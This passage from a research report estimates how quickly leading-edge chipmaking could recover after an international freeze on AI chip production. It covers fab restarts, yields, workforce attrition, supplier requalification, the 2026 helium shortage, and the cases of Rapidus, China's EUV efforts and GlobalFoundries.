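Saved settings are less reliable on machines that have changed. The right gas flow for an etching chamber depends partly on the condition of its walls and valves, so a recipe that worked before a five-year stop may now give a slightly different result. Engineers would have to adjust hundreds of machines until they matched again. At Renesas's Naka fab in 2011, test chips were as good as before within a few months, but the stop was short and the older technology tolerated more variation. Running test wafers regularly during warm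 idle would make the job easier because engineers could correct small changes one at a time.

A node that has never been in volume production has no such history to return to, but pilot lines can still raise its yields partway. According to Tom's Hardware, TSMC's 2 nm process had a lower defect density in April 2025, two quarters before mass production, than the 3, 5 and 7 nm nodes had at the same stage, even though it used a new kind of transistor. Wang (2026) reports in *TSMC says 2nm has four times as many tape-outs as 3nm* that customers have submitted four times as many finished designs for 2 nm as they had for 3 nm at the same point, which should help engineers find faults sooner.

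TSMC plans volume production of A14, the successor to its 2 nm node, in 2028, but the process still appears to have too many defects for large AI chips. In July 2026, TSMC reported a yield of close to 90 percent on a 256-megabit test memory (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). At the density of TSMC's 2 nm memory, about 38 megabits per square millimetre, the test memory would cover only 0.07 square centimetres. If defects are random, a 90 percent yield at that size means about 1.5 defects per square centimetre, or 12 on an average AI chip, and almost none of those chips would work. The calculation is rough, since memory cells are packed more tightly than other circuits and often have spares, but it suggests that A14 needs roughly a fifteenfold reduction in defect density to match 5 nm in 2020.

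Intel's 18A node shows roughly how long yields can take to improve when a company struggles. Its yields were very poor when Lip-Bu Tan became chief executive in March 2025. By November 2026, about a year after Intel began volume production, they had reached 70 percent, according to *Intel 18A yields hit 70% as company signs Microsoft as EMIB customer* (Shilov, 2026). Tan didn't explain whether this was the share of chips that pass basic tests or the share that Intel can sell, as *英特尔CEO确认* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, pointed out. If it means that 70 percent of chips of about 1 cm² work, then only about 6 percent of 8 cm² chips made with the same process would work if defects were random, or 15 percent if they were clustered.

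Other companies have different starting points. Samsung's 2 nm yield was about 55% in the spring of 2026, according to Public TV's *TSMC unveils advanced packaging breakthroughs and 2nm roadmap at symposium*. Intel is reducing defects on 14A, its next node, faster than it expected, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel 14A defect density is dropping faster than the company expected*. We can't rank these processes by yield without knowing the chip sizes.

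Production also takes time to reach full volume after yields are good. TSMC started volume production at 3 nm in late 2022. According to the company, the node accounted for 9 percent of TSMC's wafer revenue in the first quarter of 2024 and 30 percent in the second quarter of 2026. TechNode (2026) reported that the 2 nm node entered mass production in the last quarter of 2025 with faster yield learning than 3 nm, and that five fabs were due to ramp it up in 2026. It still accounted for only 3 percent of wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to TSMC. Revenue shares are only a rough measure of a ramp because they also depend on prices and on sales of older chips.

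Pilot lines that kept running through a freeze could develop a new node's transistors, get its test memories working and fix the obvious faults. Most of the rare faults would remain, because a pilot line processing 500 wafers a month would take five years to process as many wafers as a large fab does in one month.

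## Whether the engineers and suppliers would still be there

A fab can keep its settings and defect records on a server throughout a freeze, but it needs people who know how to use them. It also needs spare parts, chemicals and gases from companies that may have had few orders for years. If it lacked either the people or the supplies, a fab could take years to recover even with its tools in perfect condition.

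### Who runs a fab and how long they take to train

Process engineers manage individual steps such as etching, and adjust them when the results drift. Integration engineers make the steps work together, because a change early in the process can cause a fault hundreds of steps later. Yield engineers find out why chips fail. Technicians install, calibrate and repair the machines, with help from field engineers that ASML and other toolmakers station at or near the fab.

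Scientists and engineers make up 39 percent of the American fab workforce, as Karsten and Koslosky report in *Strengthening the U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Workforce* (2026), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Technicians hold nearly half the jobs at foundries, the fabs that make chips for other companies, and most of those jobs require only a high school diploma.

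Technicians are much quicker to train. Arizona colleges, working with Intel and TSMC, teach clean-room rules and basic tool handling in ten days. Intel's apprenticeship for facilities technicians lasts a year. Chip companies said in a 2023 US government survey that engineers from other industries typically need one to two years of extra training.

Engineers can't get experience of bringing a new node into volume production from a course. TSMC's last three major nodes reached volume production in 2020, 2022 and 2025. An engineer would probably need at least five years on the job to see two nodes through from development to full volume.

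The US chip industry was short of skilled workers even without a freeze. In 2022, it lacked about 13,000 workers, including 7,000 engineers, and 5 percent of engineering positions were unfilled. Forecasts of the extra jobs it will need to fill by 2032 range from 70,000 to 120,000, compared with total employment of about 345,000 in 2023. Companies at a roundtable that Karsten and Koslosky's centre held in 2025 worried more about a shortage of people with advanced degrees than of technicians. These shortages fit Negele and colleagues' finding that skilled labour limits how far AI chip production can grow.

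The American workforce is easier to lose because many of its engineers are foreign. International students earned six in ten of the relevant advanced degrees in 2024, and 22 percent of the industry's engineers and software developers were non-citizens in 2022. An engineer on an H-1B work visa usually has 60 days to find a new employer after losing a job. Many of those laid off in a freeze would have to leave the country, though they could still work for a restarted industry in Taiwan or India.

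Retirement would also shrink the workforce. The consultancy McKinsey estimated in 2024 that about a third of American chip workers were 55 or older. If that group's ages are evenly spread between 55 and 65, retirement would remove about a tenth of the workforce in three years and a third in ten. TSMC's staff are younger, and only around 4 to 7 percent have left each year recently, some for other chipmakers. Since most leading-edge engineers work in Taiwan and South Korea, the American figures probably overstate the effect of retirement on the industry.

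### What three or ten years would do to the workforce

A freeze would change both how many people leave the chip industry and how many join it. The industry has a history of hiring in booms and laying people off in downturns, which Karsten and Koslosky say has given it a reputation for instability. Even a short pause in hiring can leave new recruits without jobs. More than 900 people completed Arizona's ten-day course, but when employers slowed their hiring, a sizable share of the graduates surveyed were still looking for work. Few students would choose to specialise in advanced chipmaking during a freeze with no known end.

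In a simple model where a fraction $d$ of the staff leaves each year during the freeze and nobody joins, the share left after $n$ years is $(1-d)^n$. Suppose that after the freeze, each experienced worker can train two newcomers at a time over two years. Each round of training then triples the trained workforce.

| Staff leaving each year | Left after 3 years | Time to restore numbers | Left after 10 years | Time to restore numbers |
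|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (most stay on the payroll) | 86% | 2 years | 60% | 2 years |
| 15% (some layoffs) | 61% | 2 years | 20% | 4 years |
| 30% (little work or pay) | 34% | 2 years | 3% | 8 years |

After a three-year freeze, one round of training would be enough in every case, but after ten years the result would depend heavily on whether someone had paid the staff to stay.

Not all of this time would add to the delay, because companies could train people while technicians repaired tools, and a fab with 86 percent of its staff could start production before it had replaced the rest. The model also leaves out people who would come back. An engineer who had spent three years at a battery plant might return for a large raise, although fewer would do so after ten years in another career. But those who stayed might be out of practice, and they would have to teach beginners while trying to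 fix the fab.

The loss of experience with new nodes would be more uneven. After a ten-year ban on research and new production lines, almost nobody under 35 would have ramped a node. A team leader who was 45 when the ban began could still lead at 55, but many of the people who did the daily work would have moved on or become managers. Pilot lines could keep a smaller group in practice at developing a process, but not at ramping one.

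### Which jobs other chips would preserve

A freeze on only AI chips would leave most logic engineers with work. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used only about 12 percent of the world's advanced logic die production in 2025, but over 90 percent of its high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and its CoWoS packaging, TSMC's method of joining processors with memory. The people who stack memory chips and run those packaging lines would therefore lose nearly all their work. Some could move to ordinary memory or simpler packaging and keep up part of their skill.

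If governments stopped all production of advanced chips, older fabs would still make chips for cars, appliances and industrial machines. These fabs need clean-room staff, technicians, and engineers who understand etching, film deposition and defect statistics. Their lithography machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, which also prints many of the layers on an advanced chip. But nobody at these fabs would practise extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography or make the newest transistors.

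Older fabs would preserve many of the skills, but they already have their own staff, so they could hire only a fraction of the people laid off from leading-edge fabs. A company such as TSMC or Samsung, which runs both old and new fabs, might be able to rotate its best engineers through the older ones.

Under a capacity cap, fab staff would keep working, but the workers who build fabs would not. Shortages of electricians and pipefitters with clean-room experience have reportedly delayed projects in Arizona and Ohio. Karsten and Koslosky warn that even without a freeze, the builders now learning this work may disperse when the current wave of construction ends. A cap lasting several years would almost certainly disperse them, and companies would face the shortage just when they wanted to expand.

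### How TSMC moved its know-how to Arizona

TSMC's Arizona fab is a useful test of whether a mostly new workforce can learn an advanced process. TSMC announced the project in 2020 and planned to start production in 2024. In 2023 it postponed this to 2025, blaming a shortage of people who knew how to install fab equipment, and sent experienced technicians from Taiwan. It had also sent hundreds of newly hired American engineers to Taiwan, where many spent a year or more training in working fabs.

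The fab began volume production of 4 nm chips in late 2024. Dan Kim, former chief economist of the office that distributes American chip subsidies, says in ChinaTalk's *The Future of Economic Security with Dan Kim and Chris Miller* that the project was "a rough go at first" but now has competitive yields. TSMC has since set up apprenticeships for equipment, process, facilities and manufacturing technicians.

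The project took about four and a half years from announcement to production. A new fab typically takes three to five years, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), so the shortage of experienced people didn't make this one unusually slow. The good yields are also evidence against the strongest version of the argument that know-how can't be transferred outside the original team.

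However, TSMC's Arizona plant had a lot of help from Taiwan. Roughly half its workforce in 2024 came from there, and engineers in Taiwan had been making chips with the same family of processes since 2020. New staff could watch a working production line and call someone who had seen the same fault before. After a worldwide shutdown, they would have no working line to visit.

The Arizona case therefore suggests that know-how can spread to new sites within a few years if at least one experienced site survives. Recovery would be much easier if one advanced fab kept producing even a modest number of chips than if they all stopped. The surviving fab could train people for the others, though training enough people might take several rounds.

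### Suppliers that would survive and product lines that might not

ASML buys parts from about 5,000 suppliers. The German company Zeiss makes the mirrors for ASML's EUV machines, and no other company can make mirrors that are accurate enough. Zeiss also depends on specialised suppliers, so a missing coating material or measuring instrument could stop ASML's production even if ASML had no problems of its own.

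ASML could probably survive a freeze limited to the leading edge. In 2024 it sold 44 EUV machines and 374 DUV machines, and EUV accounted for a little under 40% of its revenue from new machines. Servicing and upgrading existing machines brought in €6.5 billion, nearly a quarter of total revenue. Much of that service work would continue under a capacity cap, because the fabs would still be running, but most of it would disappear in a cold shutdown of all advanced fabs.

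Many other important suppliers also have customers outside the leading edge.

| Company | What it supplies for EUV production | Other business during a freeze |
|---|---|---|
| Zeiss | Mirrors for the machines | DUV lenses, microscopes, medical equipment |
| Trumpf | Lasers that power the light source | Lasers and machines for cutting metal |
| Hoya and AGC | Blank plates for making masks, which carry the chip pattern | Other glass products and materials |
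| JSR and Tokyo Ohka Kogyo | Photoresist, a light-sensitive coating | Photoresist for older nodes |
| Lasertec | Machines that inspect EUV masks | Other inspection tools, though much of its business depends on EUV |

Few of these companies depend entirely on leading-edge orders, but their EUV product lines do. If Zeiss had no orders for EUV mirrors for five years, it could still sell microscopes, but it would be unlikely to keep a full team polishing and coating mirrors. The greatest risk is to smaller companies that make one precise part for ASML or Zeiss and have few other customers. ASML would have good reason to support them, for example by buying a few parts each year, if the terms of the freeze allowed it.

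Losing these product lines would affect expansion more than the first restart. Existing fabs have their EUV machines, so they would need spare parts, photoresist and masks but not hundreds of new machines. To return to the old trend, the industry would have to build and equip more fabs. Each stage of supply would have to be restored in turn, since Zeiss needs its own suppliers to finish a mirror and ASML needs the mirrors to finish a machine. An engineer who develops AI systems for one of Samsung's American fabs estimated that assembling an EUV machine takes four to five months, or seven to nine including installation at the fab. Those times are for a practised team with all the parts.

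Memory makers might have more flexibility. Kim says the three main makers of DRAM, the most common kind of computer memory, sell standardised products that customers can roughly substitute for one another. Processors are much harder to move to another foundry because a company designs them for one foundry's process. If Micron recovered quickly, it could help SK hynix's customers, but a quick recovery at Intel would do little for a company whose designs work only with TSMC's process.

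### Requalifying a supplier

If the maker of a critical chemical has closed its plant, a new supplier first has to make several batches and show that impurities stay extremely low in all of them. The fab then tries the chemical on test wafers. If those look good, engineers process some wafers with the old chemical and some with the new one, and compare the yields. The finished chips then need the same stress tests and customer approval as after a restart. The whole process can take a year or more.

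Comparing a new chemical with the old one would be harder after a long freeze. The old chemical might be gone or past its shelf life, and the fab might not yet have a stable process to test the new one on. If yields were poor, engineers wouldn't know at first whether to blame the chemical or the machines. Even the original supplier might have to requalify if it had moved its plant or changed its source of raw materials.

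A new chemical could also make transistors behave differently, and chip designers might then have to recheck their old designs. Designers rely on software, circuit libraries and engineering skills that they qualify together with a fab's process specifications, according to OECD work cited in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*. Rechecking would slow the return of advanced chips more than simple ones, because advanced designs leave less room for variation.

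When only one company supplies a part, the fab's best option is usually to revive that company. Its remaining staff would make trial parts, and ASML or the fab would compare them with old ones. Keeping samples, drawings and measurements from before the freeze would make this easier. If the company had closed for good, another company would first have to learn how to make the part, which could take far longer than qualifying it.

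### Suppliers wait for customers

Suppliers may also hesitate to rebuild until they are sure of enough orders. Suppliers hesitated in this way under the CHIPS Act, the 2022 American law that offered $39 billion in incentives for chip manufacturing. Officials expected materials companies to follow TSMC and other large chipmakers to the United States, but Kim recalls Taiwanese suppliers telling him to "come back when there is a third fab". Until then, exporting from Taiwan made more sense for them.

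Suppliers stayed away partly because they lacked confidence in future orders, but also because the subsidies were less generous to materials companies, which didn't qualify for the law's 25 percent investment tax credit. Kim estimates that his office would have had to pay about 40 percent of the cost of a materials project, compared with the 5 to 15 percent it could add for a project that received the credit.

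Suppliers would face a worse version of this choice after a freeze. A chemical company might want to see several fabs running before it rebuilt a plant, but the fabs couldn't run without the chemical. Advance payments or guaranteed orders could persuade the company to rebuild first. Suppliers would have more reason to move quickly than they did under the CHIPS Act, because no existing plant in Taiwan would be serving the same customers. But if the freeze had ended because an agreement collapsed, they might fear that governments would soon agree on another.

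### The helium shortage of 2026

War with Iran severely tested fabs' supply chain in 2026 by cutting off Qatar's helium. Fabs use the gas to cool wafers and to check vacuum equipment for leaks. *美伊冲突以来，氦气价格已翻三倍* (财联社, 2026) quotes the president of the American chipmaker Polar Semiconductor as saying that about 40 to 50 percent of the machines in a fab use helium.

Qatar, which collects helium while processing natural gas, supplied roughly a third of the world's 190 million cubic metres of helium in 2025, according to Middle East Forum's *Why the Iran-Israel War Matters for the World's Helium Supply*. Around 2 March, after Iranian drone strikes on the Ras Laffan gas complex and the effective closure of the Strait of Hormuz, QatarEnergy declared that it could not meet its liquefied natural gas contracts. Helium production stopped too, which removed more than 60 million cubic metres a year from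 the market.

Asian chipmakers were especially exposed. South Korea had bought about 65 percent of its helium from Qatar (Fortune, 2026). Taiwan had bought nearly 88 percent of its rare gases from Qatar in 2025, up from 46 percent four years earlier (Hsiao, 2026, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*). According to Tom's Hardware, a helium consultant estimated that chipmakers could store about six weeks' supply, and about 200 specialised containers were reportedly stuck near the strait. A Taiwanese analyst thought TSMC had enough helium for several months.

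The first effects of the helium shortage appeared among the fabs' suppliers. In late March, the China sales head of VAT, a Swiss maker of chip-equipment components, said the shortage was already affecting production at VAT and other companies (Baptista, *Helium Shipment Disruption Begins Impacting Chip Production*, 2026). VAT was looking for helium in the United States.

Chip plants kept running at their normal pace through the Middle East helium supply shock thanks to varied suppliers, underground storage and their own stocks, according to Morningstar's *Why the Middle East Helium Supply Shock Didn't Hit Chip Makers*. Oxford Economics' *Chip sector has enough helium, for now* (2026) had predicted in April that there was no immediate threat to production. By mid-July, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan were getting more of their helium from the US than from any other country (Wang, *US becomes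 top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*, 2026).

Some governments made the helium shortage worse by protecting their own supplies. Russia restricted exports in April (St. John, *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors*, 2026), and China temporarily banned them in July (Reuters, *China temporarily bans helium exports as US-Iran tensions flare again*, 2026). By October spot prices had tripled and American exports had risen 70 percent, 财联社 reported. Polar said one of its three suppliers was rationing deliveries. But a chemist interviewed in November for Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) hadn't heard of any company closing a plant.

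Qatari supply returned slowly. After a tanker carrying Qatari gas was attacked in the Strait of Hormuz on 7 July, no Qatari LNG cargo got through until the end of the month, according to Bloomberg's *Qatar sends first LNG shipment through Strait of Hormuz since tanker attack* (2026). Helium production had partly resumed by October, but shipping was still far below its prewar level. In December, Qatar's energy minister said the damaged LNG units would restart by mid-2029, as Cabral reports in *QatarEnergy's damaged facilities to be back online ahead of schedule* (2026).

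Undamaged units could return much faster. A source told reporters that QatarEnergy could restart LNG production and reach its available capacity within a month, according to Zawya's *QatarEnergy ready to restart LNG output, reach current capacity in one month*. The gap between one month and more than three years roughly parallels the difference between idling a fab and destroying it, although a gas plant is much simpler than a fab.

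The helium shortage is good evidence that chipmakers can replace lost supplies of a widely produced material when they have stocks and other sellers, but it is weak evidence about a freeze, which would stop orders rather than supplies. High prices during the shortage encouraged other producers to sell more helium to chipmakers. A freeze would leave specialised suppliers with few buyers at any price.

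Helium would probably be among the safest inputs in a freeze, because natural gas companies produce it as a by-product and hospitals and other industries also buy it. Asian chipmakers switched to American helium, but a fab that needed an EUV mirror couldn't switch to an American one. Stockpiles also offer less protection over several years, especially for photoresists and other chemicals that spoil.

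### Could AI replace the missing engineers?

AI systems can already do some of the work of chip engineers. Google has used AlphaChip to arrange the blocks in several generations of its TPU processors. In 2025 another Google system, AlphaEvolve, found a way to simplify an arithmetic circuit for a future TPU. Design is the easiest part of chipmaking to automate, because software can check many results without making a wafer.

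Process engineering is harder to automate. In a 2023 experiment by Lam Research, an American toolmaker, engineers and algorithms searched for the right settings for a simulated etching step at the lowest cost. The algorithms alone usually did worse than the best engineer. When that engineer made the early adjustments and an algorithm took over the fine-tuning, the cost fell by about half. Those algorithms started with almost no knowledge of etching. Today's language models are trained on a large technical literature, so AI could probably now take over more of the early work too.

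The engineer at Samsung's American fab doubts that this would greatly speed up production. He estimated that a hypothetical AI able to do all digital office work at ten times human speed would raise the growth of advanced chipmaking capacity over the next two or three years from 14 percent a year to about 17 or 18 percent. After three years, capacity would be only about 9 percent higher than without the AI. He said the estimate was ultimately a guess.

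His main reason is that AI can't remove the need to run wafers, since current models don't capture all the ways process steps affect one another. Suppose each attempt to raise yields takes 12 weeks of processing and 3 weeks of analysis and planning. If AI made the analysis and planning ten times faster, the cycle would shrink from 15 weeks to 12.3, and engineers would learn only about 22 percent faster.

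But AI could also choose better experiments. If it halved the number of cycles needed, yields would recover about 2.4 times as fast as without AI. Halving the cycles seems plausible for a node with years of defect records, but less certain for a new node, where the most important faults may be ones nobody has seen.

AI might also matter more after a freeze than in the case the Samsung engineer considered, because his industry still had its engineers. If most of them had left, companies would have a much greater need for an AI that could search the old records, explain faults and train newcomers. The AI would do this better if companies had done the kind of "smart shutdown" that RAND's study recommends for aircraft lines, and had recorded failed experiments as well as successful ones.

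Physical work would still take time. Machines already carry wafers around advanced fabs, but technicians repair the tools, and robots would need months of testing before fab operators trusted them with expensive equipment. The Samsung engineer expects the pace to depend more on the supply of lithography machines, fab construction and wafer processing time than on technicians, whom he says companies can train fairly quickly. AI could therefore remove much of the delay caused by missing engineers, but less of the delay caused by missing mirrors or photoresist, because suppliers would have to rebuild their plants and requalify their products.

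## Whether node progress would return to its old trend

Once its staff and suppliers were back, the chip industry could return to the nodes it had before the freeze. Catching up to the old trend would be harder, because the industry would also need nodes that nobody had ever put into production.

The interval between TSMC's nodes has grown from about two years, between 7 nm in 2018 and 5 nm in 2020, to nearly three, between 2 nm and A14, which is due in 2028. At the slower pace, an industry five years behind would be missing fewer than two nodes. If it then launched a node every two years while the trend called for one every three, each launch would recover one year, so closing the gap would take five nodes and ten years. The industry would also have to keep up a pace that TSMC last managed when nodes were easier to develop.

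### From the laboratory to volume production

Researchers start on a new transistor long before anyone sells it. TSMC's 2 nm node uses gate-all-around transistors, in which the gate, the part that switches the current, surrounds thin sheets of silicon instead of covering only three sides of the channel, as in the older design. IBM and its partners showed test chips with such sheets in 2017, IBM announced a 2 nm process in 2021, and TSMC's version reached volume production more than four years later. With lead times this long, a short ban on research would leave chipmakers with plenty of untried ideas but too few that somebody had already made work on full-size wafers.

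A chipmaker next builds the transistors on a pilot line. Early test runs typically involve small chips with simple cells of SRAM, the fast memory on the processor, according to heise's *Chip manufacturer Rapidus presents its first 2-nanometer wafer*. The cells repeat in a regular grid, so testers can see which ones fail.

Once the transistors behave predictably, the chipmaker gives customers a process design kit (PDK), which contains the layout rules and a model of how each component behaves. Customers use it to design test chips and then products. The fab then starts trial production, making customers' chips before it has finished qualifying the process. TrendForce, citing a Taiwanese newspaper, reports that the first fab at TSMC's new site in central Taiwan will complete trial production by the end of 2027 and start volume production in the second half of 2028.

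Some of this work needs only computers and people. The rest needs wafers.

| Stage | Could go on without wafers | Needs wafers or new tools |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Simulating materials and transistors, publishing results | Making experimental transistors and measuring them |
| Process development | Choosing dimensions, planning the order of steps | Running the whole process on a pilot line |
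| Design preparation | Drawing circuit libraries, drafting the PDK | Correcting the PDK with measurements from test chips |
| Trial production | Planning inspections and tests | Making customers' chips and removing the common faults |
| Volume production | Very little | Finding the rare faults |

Simulation can narrow the options but can't identify the best one. Engineers calibrate their models against measurements from real chips, and the models become less reliable the more a design differs from the chips they measured. After five years of simulation alone, a company might have a dozen plausible processes and no good way to choose among them. University laboratories could make a few transistors by hand, which would show that a device can work but not whether a fab could make billions of them on every wafer.

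Companies would lose much less time if governments let pilot lines run during the freeze. They could get as far as a corrected PDK and customers' test chips, leaving only the last two stages for after the freeze. Those would take a year or two for TSMC's next node. A ban like Article VIII of the MIRI draft could stop the pilot lines and perhaps some of the simulation.

### What the roadmap settles and what it leaves open

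The industry publishes its plans unusually far ahead. The International Roadmap for Devices and Systems, written by engineers under the professional body IEEE, lists 2 nm for 2025, 1.5 nm for 2028 and 1 nm for 2031, with further steps into the late 2030s. Companies give more detail about nearer nodes. TSMC says its A14 node will be up to 15 percent faster than its 2 nm node at the same power, or use up to 30 percent less power at the same speed, and will fit over 20 percent more logic into the same area. Rapidus, a Japanese start-up, hopes to begin 1.4 nm production in 2029, according to TrendForce's *Rapidus Reportedly Eyes 2029 1.4nm Production with 2nd Hokkaido Fab* (2025).

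Engineers expect that in the early 2030s they will stack the two kinds of transistor that every logic circuit needs, instead of placing them side by side. Several companies showed small working examples in 2023. After stacked transistors, materials only a few atoms thick might replace the silicon channel.

These plans give sizes, dates and the general shape of the transistor, but leave out most of what a fab would need to know. Nobody has yet shown how to wire the lower transistor in a stack and remove its heat at high yield. Very thin copper wires conduct badly, and the possible replacements have their own problems. SRAM cells have almost stopped shrinking. No one can grow channels a few atoms thick over a whole wafer with few enough defects.

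The industry doesn't agree on how to reach the next node. The Belgian research institute imec says that printing the finest 1.4 nm layers in one exposure requires High-NA EUV, a new generation of ASML machine with larger optics, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus fab roadmap examined* (2026). TSMC has said it can make A14, its 1.4 nm node, by using its present machines more cleverly. Both may be right, since the choice is between expensive machines and extra process steps. A company coming out of a freeze would have to make the same choice with less recent data.

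Roadmaps have also been badly wrong. Chipmakers hoped to use EUV in the second half of the 2000s, but the first chips made with it went on sale in 2019. Intel planned volume production of its 10 nm node for 2016 but didn't achieve it until 2019, largely because it tried to introduce too many changes at once. The delay happened even though Intel knew what it wanted to build, had plenty of money and never stopped running its fabs.

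After spending a freeze on paper studies, chipmakers might try to catch up quickly by combining two nodes' worth of changes in the first node they launched. This would save years if it worked, but if the node failed, engineers would have more possible causes to check than with a normal node.

### Rapidus and the jump to 2 nm

Rapidus is the best current test of whether a company can reach the leading edge quickly by following others. Toyota, Sony, SoftBank and five other Japanese companies founded it in 2022. Japan's own chipmakers had stopped at about 40 nm, which TSMC put into production in 2008. Rapidus is therefore trying to skip every node between 40 nm and the leading edge.

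Rapidus got much of the knowledge from IBM, which had developed a 2 nm process but no longer ran any chip plants. The two companies signed a partnership in December 2022. Tom's Hardware reports that Rapidus sent more than 150 engineers to IBM's research site in Albany, New York, during 2023 and 2024, and that about 80 of them later returned to transfer the process to a new fab in Chitose, on the northern island of Hokkaido. Construction of the fab began in September 2023. ASML delivered an EUV machine in December 2024, and the pilot line started up in April 2025.

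Three months later the company had transistors that behaved as expected. Bloomberg Law's *Japan Inches Toward AI Goals With Rapidus' First Chip Prototype* (2025) reports that its president, Atsuyoshi Koike, didn't disclose how many of the first chips worked. Still, it's impressive that the company went from the IBM agreement to a working gate-all-around transistor in under three years, in a country that had never made even the previous kind on its own.

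By November 2026 Rapidus still hadn't managed the next step, making working SRAM, according to unnamed people quoted in 东方财富网's *日本芯片初创Rapidus或无法如期量产 关键SRAM技术未能取得突破* (2026). They said the company had needed it by the summer to stay on schedule and was at least several months behind. 金融界's *日本2nm，悬了！* (2026) explains that each SRAM cell contains several transistors with closely matched electrical properties, and that an advanced processor needs hundreds of millions of cells. Small variations that would be harmless in one test transistor can therefore make the memory useless.

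On 3 December 2026 Rapidus postponed its high-performance 2 nm chips for AI data centres to the year ending March 2029 or later, according to 凤凰网's *日本Rapidus因AI拉高客户要求推迟尖端芯片量产* (2026). Simpler 2 nm chips, for uses such as cars and robots, are still due by March 2028. Rapidus blames customers' rising requirements. According to Japanese press reports relayed by 环球时报's *研发卡壳，日本“芯片国家队”推迟出货* (2026), the company is also having trouble with stable production and making slow progress on memory cells, and yields will take time to improve even after volume production starts.

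Rapidus would therefore start making its simpler chips a little over two years after TSMC's 2 nm node, and its AI chips at least two and a half years after. If it keeps to the new dates, it will have gone from nothing to 2 nm in about five and a half years. TSMC took 17 years to get from 40 nm to 2 nm, so following others would have let Rapidus reach 2 nm roughly three times as fast.

Rapidus needed more than money to move that fast. The Japanese government had provided ¥2.6 trillion, about $17 billion, by June 2026, according to TechNews' *Rapidus 拚量產晶片，日本政府加碼投資* (2026). Tom's Hardware cites an estimate that Rapidus needs about ¥5 trillion to reach stable 2 nm production. It also reported in July that more than 60 companies were in talks with Rapidus but that none had committed to a large order. Buyers can already get 2 nm chips from TSMC, so they have little reason to wait for a new manufacturer.

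Rapidus moved quickly because others had kept working. ASML had spent decades perfecting the machine that Rapidus installed, and IBM had already built the kind of transistor it used. After a global freeze, TSMC would have far better engineers than Rapidus, with practice at several earlier nodes, but it would have nobody to copy for the nodes it had missed. Rapidus's progress is evidence that an industry could quickly regain a node that somebody had once made to work, but it is much weaker evidence of how quickly anyone could develop a new one.

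The SRAM trouble also matters for the claim that each node builds on the last. Rapidus skipped nodes and still built the newest type of transistor. But its trouble with SRAM may show that experience from older nodes matters most in the next step, when engineers have to make hundreds of millions of transistors match. *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node* (Shilov, 2026) describes that step as considerably harder than demonstrating the transistors. TSMC's veterans would already have much of this experience if enough of them stayed.

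### China's 5 nm-class chips and EUV prototype

China is following the leaders but cannot buy their best tools. The Dutch government has never allowed ASML to ship an EUV machine to China. SMIC, China's largest maker of chips for other companies, prints its finest layers with older DUV machines and repeats the exposure several times to draw lines closer together. Each extra step costs money and can ruin chips.

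SMIC's first 7 nm-class chip for a mass-market phone appeared in 2023, about five years after TSMC began volume production at 7 nm. In December 2025, the analysis firm TechInsights found a 5 nm-class SMIC chip in a new Huawei phone, again about five years after TSMC's equivalent, though the firm judged it much less dense than true 5 nm chips. SMIC moved at roughly TSMC's old pace, even though it had a known target and help from Liang Mong-song, a former TSMC research leader.

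This suggests that a target helps engineers less when they lack the tools that first made it reachable, which would matter if governments had dismantled ASML's production during a freeze. It isn't a fair test of engineers who could use EUV.

China is also trying to build those tools. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen had completed an EUV prototype early that year, using former ASML engineers and parts from older ASML machines. Around 100 recent graduates took components apart and reassembled them. The prototype could generate EUV light but had made no working chips. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

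ASML built its first EUV prototype in 2001 and took about 18 years to go from that to commercial chips. If the Chinese team did it in five, the former staff and the dismantled machines would have saved more than a decade. But the prototype still hadn't made a chip by August 2026 (James, 2026, *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*). In October a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed a 15-watt EUV light source (Li, 2026, *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*). The company says that 90 percent of the parts are Chinese, but the source is still three to five years from mass production.

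ASML's current sources produce several hundred watts, and weaker light makes exposure take longer. If speed were proportional to power, a machine that prints 200 wafers an hour with a 500-watt source would print about six with 15 watts. Even with a brighter source, the Chinese teams would need mirrors and a way to keep the machine stable for months. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) is similarly cautious about the recent announcements.

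Older technology has been easier to reproduce, though not in large quantities. China began mass production of its own immersion DUV machines in 2026, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). Immersion machines, which ASML has sold since the 2000s, print through a thin layer of water to sharpen the pattern. James puts Chinese output at five lithography machines a year, compared with ASML's 130.

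The Shenzhen project is relevant to a freeze mainly because it shows how much engineers can learn from a finished machine and a few of the people who built it. If a government dispersed ASML's staff but left the company's machines in the fabs, other countries would still have a great deal to work with. If it also scrapped the machines, a new team would have to rely on drawings and memory, and even the Chinese engineers, who have actual parts to examine, haven't caught up yet.

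### GlobalFoundries, which never came back

GlobalFoundries' experience is evidence against a quick return to the old trend. In August 2018, the American company indefinitely stopped work on its own 7 nm process after years of development, even though customers were due to finish their first designs for it late that year. Bringing the process into production would have cost billions of dollars more, and most of the company's customers didn't need chips that advanced. AMD, its most important customer at the leading edge, moved its 7 nm products to TSMC.

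Eight years later, GlobalFoundries still makes nothing more advanced than 12 nm. It has enough customers and working fabs, and does good business in chips for cars, phones and radios, but it hasn't tried to return to more advanced nodes. The case is therefore no evidence of how long a return would take or how much its engineers forgot. It does show how a firm can lose its reason to return. TSMC kept improving and took the customers who might have paid for GlobalFoundries' next node.

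In a global freeze, no rival would pull ahead in this way, so TSMC, Samsung and Intel would restart in roughly the same positions relative to each other. Each would still have to decide whether the next node was worth tens of billions of dollars. After several years with little leading-edge revenue, and with another freeze possible, one of them might stop developing leading-edge nodes, as GlobalFoundries did. Progress could continue with two companies, or even one, but buyers would have less choice and the remaining companies would have less reason to hurry.

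### A search for technologies that returned to trend

Chipmaking has too few cases to settle the question, so it makes sense to look at other technologies. Jeffrey Heninger did this at the end of 2023 in a report for the research group AI Impacts, *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, and his answer was "No".

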